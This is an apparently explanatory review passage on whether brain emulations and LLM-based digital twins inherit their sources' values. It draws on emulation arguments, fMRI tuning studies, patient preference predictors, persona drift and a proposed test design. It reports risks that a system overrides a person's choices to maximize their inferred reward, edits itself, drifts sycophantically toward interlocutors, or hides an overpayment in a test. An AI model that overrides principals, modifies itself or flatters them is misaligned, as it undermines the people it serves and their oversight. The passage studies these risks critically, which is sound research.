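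In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) showed that a network's outputs only loosely constrain its score for matching brain activity. They changed the weights of one vision network in directions that barely affected its answers. Its score for IT cortex ranged from 0.618 to 0.719, a wider range than they found across seven different networks. On neurons and images they hadn't used to guide the changes, the range shrank from 0.101 to 0.039, which is still large for a network whose answers stayed nearly the same.

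Stricter tests can separate some of these models. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision models with fMRI recordings of ten people watching short videos. With a linear readout, the best models predicted a person's brain activity about as well as another person's brain did. The researchers then checked whether a model that matched one brain region also had that region's usual pattern of similarity to all the other regions. This pattern was very consistent from person to person, but every model fell short of it, including some with the highest scores on ordinary tests.

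These studies are about vision, where researchers control the input and can check the answers. Inferring motives is likely to be harder, because the inputs include a person's memories and the state of their body, and researchers have no known correct answers to compare their inferences with.

### Byrnes's case for understanding the brain

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks researchers should study where motives come from instead of trying to infer them from an adult brain. As Mineault and colleagues summarize his view, about 96 percent of the brain, including the cortex, learns from scratch during life. A much smaller "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inborn circuits that supply the rewards. Adult values are too complicated to decipher directly, but the inborn circuits that give rise to them may be fairly simple. Byrnes wants to find the circuits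 behind human social and moral intuitions, edit them and build them into AI.

He also doubts that anyone can emulate a brain without understanding it. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, he describes the brain cells that release a pulse of the hormone oxytocin every few minutes when a baby suckles. This behavior is easy to describe, but researchers took decades to reproduce it from the properties of individual neurons, even though they knew what result they were looking for. In another example, animals learn to avoid a food that made them sick hours later, through chemical changes in neurons that last up to eight hours. A modeler who assumed that only the last few seconds mattered would find the data baffling.

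Byrnes argues more broadly that modelers who don't know what a part of the brain is for can't tell whether an error in their model matters or which measurement they are missing. He mainly criticizes emulation built up from individual neurons. Advocates of low-fidelity emulation accept much of this criticism and respond by aiming directly for the right behavior. They still face the problem of missing measurements, because a network that receives only a few seconds of recent activity can't learn an effect that takes hours.

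Byrnes sees a safety risk in understanding how an emulation works, because people could then give it ten times as many cortical neurons or replace its drives with a desire to raise a company's share price. He would prefer an unreadable copy of a smart, kind adult that breaks if anyone tries to change it, because people could run many fast copies and let them work on AI safety. But he doesn't believe that anyone can build such a copy.

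A low-fidelity twin would not be the tamper-proof copy he wants, because engineers can retrain a neural network without understanding it.

### When an accurate copy is enough

Low-fidelity emulation does not need to separate goals from errors. A twin that reproduces π does what the person would do, errors included, so nobody has to write down a reward function.

In familiar situations this is a good answer. A twin of the grandfather that captures pieces, loses and congratulates his granddaughter is an accurate copy whichever explanation is correct. Imitation can also be safer than IRL. An IRL system that wrongly inferred he wanted to lose might sabotage his games, while the twin would make only the mistakes he makes himself. If the recordings include his reactions to advice, the twin can also predict whether he would welcome some.

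But suppose someone offers him a new option, such as an earpiece that whispers the best move. He would probably accept if he wants to win and refuse if he wants to lose, but nothing in the recordings indicates which he wants. A twin will still accept or refuse, depending on details of its training that the data didn't determine. Huang and colleagues found a simple case of this in small networks that had learned to store three bits of information. They altered the networks' internal workings while preserving their outputs in the original task. When the networks then had to hold the information for longer, the memory of one altered version drifted.

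Making the twin more capable creates a similar problem, even in familiar situations. To make it better at chess, an engineer has to replace its planner p with a stronger one, p*. The new behavior, p*(R), depends on the reward function R, which imitation was supposed to make unnecessary. The improved twin beats the granddaughter every time if its goal is to win, and loses more convincingly if its goal is to lose.

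This matters more if the twin acts on other people's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system designed to maximize an irrational person's reward can achieve a higher reward, by its own estimate, if it overrides that person's choices.

Self-modification is harder still, because a twin that can edit itself has to decide which of its tendencies are faults. The grandfather's twin should remove the urge to capture if he wants to win, but keep it if he wants to lose. No human recording can show how someone makes such a choice, since people can't rewrite their own brains in this way. An early mistake could also be hard to undo, because the edited twin would decide on the next edit.

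## Whether the models inherit their sources' values

The hope that an emulation would be safer than other AI depends heavily on value inheritance, the transfer of a person's values to the model. This term can mean three different things. Suppose a woman says that honesty matters more to her than money.

| Claim | What it would mean for her twin |
|---|---|
| Prediction | It correctly predicts what she says about honesty and what she would choose |
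| Costly action | When it acts on its own, it reports a billing error in its favor, even though this lowers its score on its task |
| Persistence | It still reports the error in situations unlike any in her data, after hours of pressure, and after engineers make it more capable |

An actor who had studied a person closely could predict all her answers and still keep money that she would return. If her digital twin correctly predicts that she would return a large sum, that is evidence only that the twin can predict her behavior, because it gives up no money by making the prediction.

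### Bostrom's argument and partial copies

Bostrom argues that an emulation should have motives similar to a human's because it comes from a human. The argument is strongest for an accurate whole brain emulation, which follows the same internal rules as the original. The copy includes whatever part of those rules makes the person kind, without anyone having to identify it.

Mineault and colleagues object that the same reasoning applies to aggression and power-seeking. Copying an unusually moral person might reduce this problem, but *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) points out that an emulated brain may not be as moral as the original, because its environment and abilities would be so different. Many people who have never abused power have never had much of it, and they depend on neighbors and employers who would object. An emulation that could copy itself and run at high speed might not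 depend on anyone. Even for a perfect copy, then, Bostrom's argument supports persistence much less than it supports the other two claims.

The argument that a model inherits its source's values is weaker for low-fidelity models, which don't share the original's internal rules. According to the review, an AI merely inspired by the brain could be less safe than an emulation because it might lack the safeguards of an exact copy.

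A model could fail to inherit its source's emotions. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018) suggests that emotions may be the foundation of human values. It divides those values into what people share with other mammals, what human thought adds, and what several thousand years of social and cultural evolution produced. Written records contain a great deal of thought and culture, and they also describe emotions. But a model could learn from these descriptions what frightened parents do without having anything that plays the role of fear in a situation nobody has written about.

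Defenders of low-fidelity emulation can reply that the most efficient way for a model to predict what a kind person will do in thousands of varied situations may be to have something that works like kindness. This is possible, but it again assumes that training on outputs recovers the underlying structure. Brain recordings should make that recovery more likely if they contain traces of motives that behavior doesn't reveal.

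### Training on moral judgments in the brain

In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) made what they believe was the first attempt to bring language models closer to the brain using recordings of people making moral judgments. The data came from 39 people who read stories in an fMRI scanner about harmful, impure or morally neutral acts, some of them accidental. Each story described the background, action, outcome and intent in four separate parts, and participants then rated how wrong the act was from 1 to 4. Brown, Dungan and colleagues (2016) describe the task in *Moral judgments of intentional and accidental moral violations*.

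Karpov and colleagues divided the brain into 1,024 regions and trained four language models, with 108 million to 864 million parameters, to predict the activity in each region. They also trained the models on everyday moral questions from a benchmark called ETHICS. The table shows the models' average accuracy on new ETHICS questions, with and without training on the brain data.

| Model | ETHICS only | ETHICS and fMRI |
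|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 58.3% | 57.0% |
| BERT-large | 59.2% | 62.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 79.0% | 80.6% |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 64.1% | 52.9% |

These differences mean little, because results for the same model varied widely from one training run to the next. With RoBERTa-large, for example, some runs did no better than chance and others exceeded 90 percent. Variation this large would have hidden a real gain of a few percentage points.

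The training also did not make the models more brain-like. For DeBERTa, the average correlation between predicted and recorded activity on held-out data was 0.271 before any fine-tuning and 0.273 after training on both datasets together. Every other combination Karpov and colleagues report, for any model, lowered the correlation. The models predicted activity in regions involved in moral reasoning no better than in visual regions, which were included as a control.

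The study therefore leaves open the most important question, whether a model with more brain-like moral processing would make better moral judgments, because Karpov and colleagues never produced such a model. It does show that this method failed with this much data, and they call for larger datasets. Even a clear success would have supported only the prediction claim. ETHICS measures whether a model agrees with common moral judgments, not with those of the 39 people scanned, who were judging other people's actions rather than deciding what to do themselves.

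A later experiment on social understanding had more success. *The One Where They Brain-Tune for Social Cognition* (2025) describes models tuned on brain recordings of people watching *Friends*, with a focus on the superior temporal sulcus, a region that helps people interpret each other's behavior. The tuned models became better at detecting sarcasm, even when the researchers removed all the *Friends* clips from the test, but they did not improve on a dataset from a very different context. Kind and cruel people can both detect sarcasm, so this improvement is not evidence that the models inherited anyone's values.

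*The Moral Foundations MRI Collection* (Hopp, Youk and colleagues, 2026) provides better data on moral judgment. It combines four fMRI studies of 152 adults from several countries, who all rated the same moral scenarios, so researchers could tune a model on one person's scans and check whether it predicts that person's ratings better than it predicts other people's. Karpov and colleagues' design could not have detected inheritance from an individual in this way.

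### The moral and political views of LLM twins

There is more evidence on LLM twins, but nearly all of it concerns prediction. The Stanford interview twins predicted people's answers well on a survey that includes moral and political attitudes, but in games for real money their predictions were no better than guessing the average choice. The Columbia twins exaggerated political differences, so a conservative who supports limits on hidden fees could easily have a twin that opposes them.

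Much of the other research on AI and morality doesn't compare a model with a particular person. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes one study that compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with people's ratings, and another in which people judged GPT-4o's moral reasoning to be slightly more moral, trustworthy and correct than that of a representative sample of Americans or an expert ethicist. The second result is encouraging for anyone who wants moral advice from a chatbot, but it is a reason for concern about twins, because a model that reasons more acceptably than most people is not reproducing how most people reason.

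Digital twins of people from some cultures may also start out less accurate. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* cites a 2026 study in which language models captured the world's moral diversity poorly and stereotyped people from different cultures.

Language models can be surprisingly good at predicting what people value, even without any personal data. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans which of two life stories they would prefer for themselves. The stories differed in features such as income, length of life and working conditions. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

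This doesn't require any insight into individuals. If a share p of people prefer one story, a model that always picks the more popular story matches a random person with probability p, while two random people match each other with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

If 70 percent of people give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, a model that always predicts that answer is right 70 percent of the time, but two people chosen at random agree only 58 percent of the time. The model predicts a person's answer better than a random stranger's answer does whenever the majority is larger than 50 percent but short of 100 percent. Predicting someone's values better than a stranger would is therefore a low standard for a digital twin, which should also outperform a model that uses no information about the person.

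### Predicting what a patient would want

Medicine provides the most practical test of whether a model can stand in for someone's values. When a patient can't communicate, doctors often ask a relative to choose the treatment that the patient would have chosen. According to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), relatives' accuracy rarely exceeds 68 percent. A model could therefore be useful even if it didn't always predict the patient's choice.

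*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea of a patient preference predictor to 2007 and credits the formal proposal to Annette Rid and David Wendler in 2014. Their predictor would use large surveys to relate treatment preferences to characteristics such as age, education and religion. Critics objected that this would treat patients as members of a group and ignore their own reasons.

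Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend a personalized version of preference prediction, in which developers would fine-tune a language model on the patient's own data to create an LLM twin for medical decisions. As of April 2026, they had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. Researchers told Ars Technica in October 2025 that no hospital had deployed an AI surrogate, though the first steps toward a pilot were under way in the United States.

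The closest thing to a working version uses conventional machine learning. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes three models trained on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether someone would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation. One model used demographics, another used information that a medical record would probably contain, and the third added more about the person's own preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best reached 70.6 percent accuracy. Earp and colleagues note that two of the developers, Starke and Jox, had earlier criticized the personalized proposal.

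An accuracy of 70.6 percent is more impressive the more evenly the participants were divided. If 65 percent of them wanted resuscitation, predicting yes for everyone would be right 65 percent of the time. The demographic model also predicted better than partners did, which suggests that a predictor can beat relatives without learning much about what makes a patient unusual.

*Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, tested whether GPT-4 could predict a patient's choice from the patient's other choices. Each of 605 patients had made six choices, each between two donor kidneys, weighing a longer wait against how long and how well the kidney would function. The researchers gave GPT-4 some of a patient's choices and had it predict one they had held back. It was right 75.5 percent of the time when given one other choice and 80.0 percent when given five.

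However, the patients were synthetic. Cheng and colleagues generated the choices with a statistical model fitted to real patients' answers, so each synthetic patient weighed the same considerations in the same way every time, apart from random variation. Real patients may be less consistent. The result shows that GPT-4 can infer a simple set of priorities from a few examples, which is necessary but not sufficient for predicting values.

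Testing a predictor on real patients is difficult in principle because, as Earp and colleagues explain, nobody can ask an incapacitated patient for the right answer. Patients who recover may give a different answer from the one they would have given before they became ill. Researchers therefore usually give healthy people hypothetical cases and compare their answers with the predictions of relatives or software. Earp and colleagues suggest studying people shortly before they lose the capacity to decide. They also credit two of their commentators with the idea of having the model draft an advance directive that the person can correct while still able.

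These tests all measure prediction, and most use hypothetical choices. Earp and colleagues draw some confidence from the accuracy of about 85 percent originally reported for the Stanford twins, but that figure is normalized, and the survey questions had much lower stakes.

Patients' preferences also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 percent of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. A twin built when someone was healthy could accurately reflect views that the person later abandoned. A model with the person's values therefore has to change its answers when, and only when, the person would.

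### Where a twin's values come from

A twin's answer can come from the person's data, from what the base model learned about similar people, or from the developer's post-training. Researchers can separate these influences by changing one while keeping the others fixed.

The Columbia study varied how much personal data the models received. Judging by the squared correlations, demographics alone explained about 2.1 percent of the variance in people's answers, and adding hundreds of answers about each person raised this to 3.9 percent. The outcomes covered many subjects besides values, so the figure for values alone could be higher or lower.

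*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) separates a model's default recommendation from its response to a patient's values. Models recommend treatment for the same medical case, either with no information about the patient's preferences or with one of 12 statements about them. The statements cover opposite ends of six values, such as quality of life against length of life. The models also rate how aggressive their recommendation is from 1 to 5. Suppose a model's rating is 4.0 with no stated preference, 3.8 for a patient who puts quality of life first and 4.2 for one who wants to live as long as possible. The patient's values would change the rating by only 0.4 points between the two extremes, and both recommendations would still be aggressive because of the model's default. Researchers could run the same comparison on a twin by removing or reversing the evidence of one value in its data.

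The default can change when a developer releases a new model. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested 12 language models on 50 medical dilemmas, ten times each. GPT-5.2 answered almost the same way every time in 40 of the cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol, tested later, did so in 46. The paper concludes that a model's value profile applies only to that version. An upgrade could therefore change a twin's decisions even though the person and the data stayed the same. Greater consistency isn't always an improvement, since the twin of someone torn between two treatments should sometimes choose one and sometimes the other.

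Giving a model more text about a person doesn't necessarily make it reflect more of that person's values. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* cites a 2025 study in which simulated opinions became more skewed as researchers gave the models more persona text written by a language model. Medical records can have a similar problem. According to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, they reflect institutions' perspectives and often leave out the preferences of marginalized patients. When those preferences are missing, the model has to fall back on its defaults, which raises the paper's question of whose values the model reflects.

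Researchers could measure the influence of post-training by giving the same personal data to a base model and its post-trained version. Binz and colleagues did this with short profiles, though their experiments mostly weren't about values. Applied to values, the comparison would show whether a twin's generosity or caution comes from the person or from the company that trained the model.

### Personas in long conversations and under pressure

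Even if a twin starts with its source's values, it may lose them during use. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) cites an experiment in which models playing assigned characters in political debates drifted toward their own default positions. It also cites evidence that models trained with human feedback adapt their answers to the views of whoever they are talking to, and that groups of models converge more strongly in debates than groups of people do. A stubborn person's twin might therefore give way in an argument that the person would have continued.

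*MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studied whether simulated characters would rewrite their own moral rules. The study placed 25 characters, ranging from deeply helpful to ruthless, in a virtual world where water was scarce and characters who ran out of it died. Claude Haiku 4.5 controlled every character. Each character had a permanent profile of its values, personality, goals and moral boundaries, and an editable copy of that profile. After a character had accumulated enough important memories, the model compared the two profiles and decided whether to revise the editable one.

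Over nine runs, the characters added 111 moral boundaries, 27 of them about avoiding self-deception. A ruthless character called Drusa, for example, added "I will not use spiritual language to mask the will to power." In separate, shorter runs, Ng and colleagues varied how many important memories a character needed before it could reconsider its profile. Five of the 25 characters changed their profiles at the lowest threshold, two at the middle one and one at the highest.

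This suggests that a persona is less stable when the model has more opportunities to reconsider it, but the evidence is weak because there was only one run per threshold. A ruthless character that adopts kinder rules may be reverting to the helpful behavior that post-training rewards. It may also be responding to scarcity, or to a prompt that shows two profiles and so implies that one should change. Ng and colleagues can't distinguish these explanations without a comparison group of characters with no assigned persona.

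The experiment bears only on whether stated values persist, and Ng and colleagues warn that a character's description of itself may not match its actions. The characters were also fictional, so nobody could check whether a real person in the same situation would have made the same changes.

### How to test for inheritance

Researchers could test all three claims on the same few hundred volunteers. They would build the volunteers' twins from interviews and surveys, then make no further changes to them. They would record the twins' predictions before the volunteers made new decisions with real consequences, such as how much of their pay to give to charity, whether to report an accidental overpayment and how long to continue a dull task that benefits a stranger. Several weeks later, the volunteers would make similar decisions again, which would show how consistent the volunteers' choices are.

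A suitable score for the prediction claim is

G = (A_twin − A_base) / (A_retest − A_base)

Here A_twin is the twin's accuracy, A_retest is how accurately people's earlier decisions predict their later ones, and A_base is the same model's accuracy with either demographics or no personal data, whichever is higher. Suppose the model is right 62 percent of the time with no data, 64 percent with demographics and 68 percent as a full twin, while people match their own earlier decisions 80 percent of the time. Then G is 4/16, or 0.25. Normalized accuracy would be much higher, at 68/80, or 0.85.

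Researchers should also compare each twin with a different volunteer of similar age, education and politics. If the twin matches both people equally well, it has learned about a type of person rather than an individual. With 400 volunteers, the correlation for a single decision would have a standard error of about 0.05. That is small enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.20 from zero, but perhaps not from the 0.145 that the Columbia twins reached with demographics.

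To test whether a twin will give something up to act on a value, researchers would have to let it act. They could tell each twin to earn as much as possible in a simulated job, then give it an overpayment that it could hide. Reporting the money would lower the twin's score, which is not the same as a person giving up real money but does work against the twin's assigned goal. The main comparison would be between the twins of volunteers who reported their own overpayment and the twins of those who kept it. If both groups of twins report the money equally often, their honesty probably comes from the underlying model. That might be good for safety, but the twins would not have inherited it from the volunteers.

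To test whether the values persist, the researchers could repeat the decisions after someone has spent hours arguing with the twins for the other choice. They should put the same arguments to the volunteers, because some volunteers would change their minds and their twins should too. They could also transfer the personal data to a more capable model, or train the twins further on unrelated tasks, and check whether the differences between the twins remain. The effect of greater abilities is the hardest to test, because researchers can measure whether a more capable twin chooses differently but can't give the volunteers the same abilities to find out what they would have chosen.
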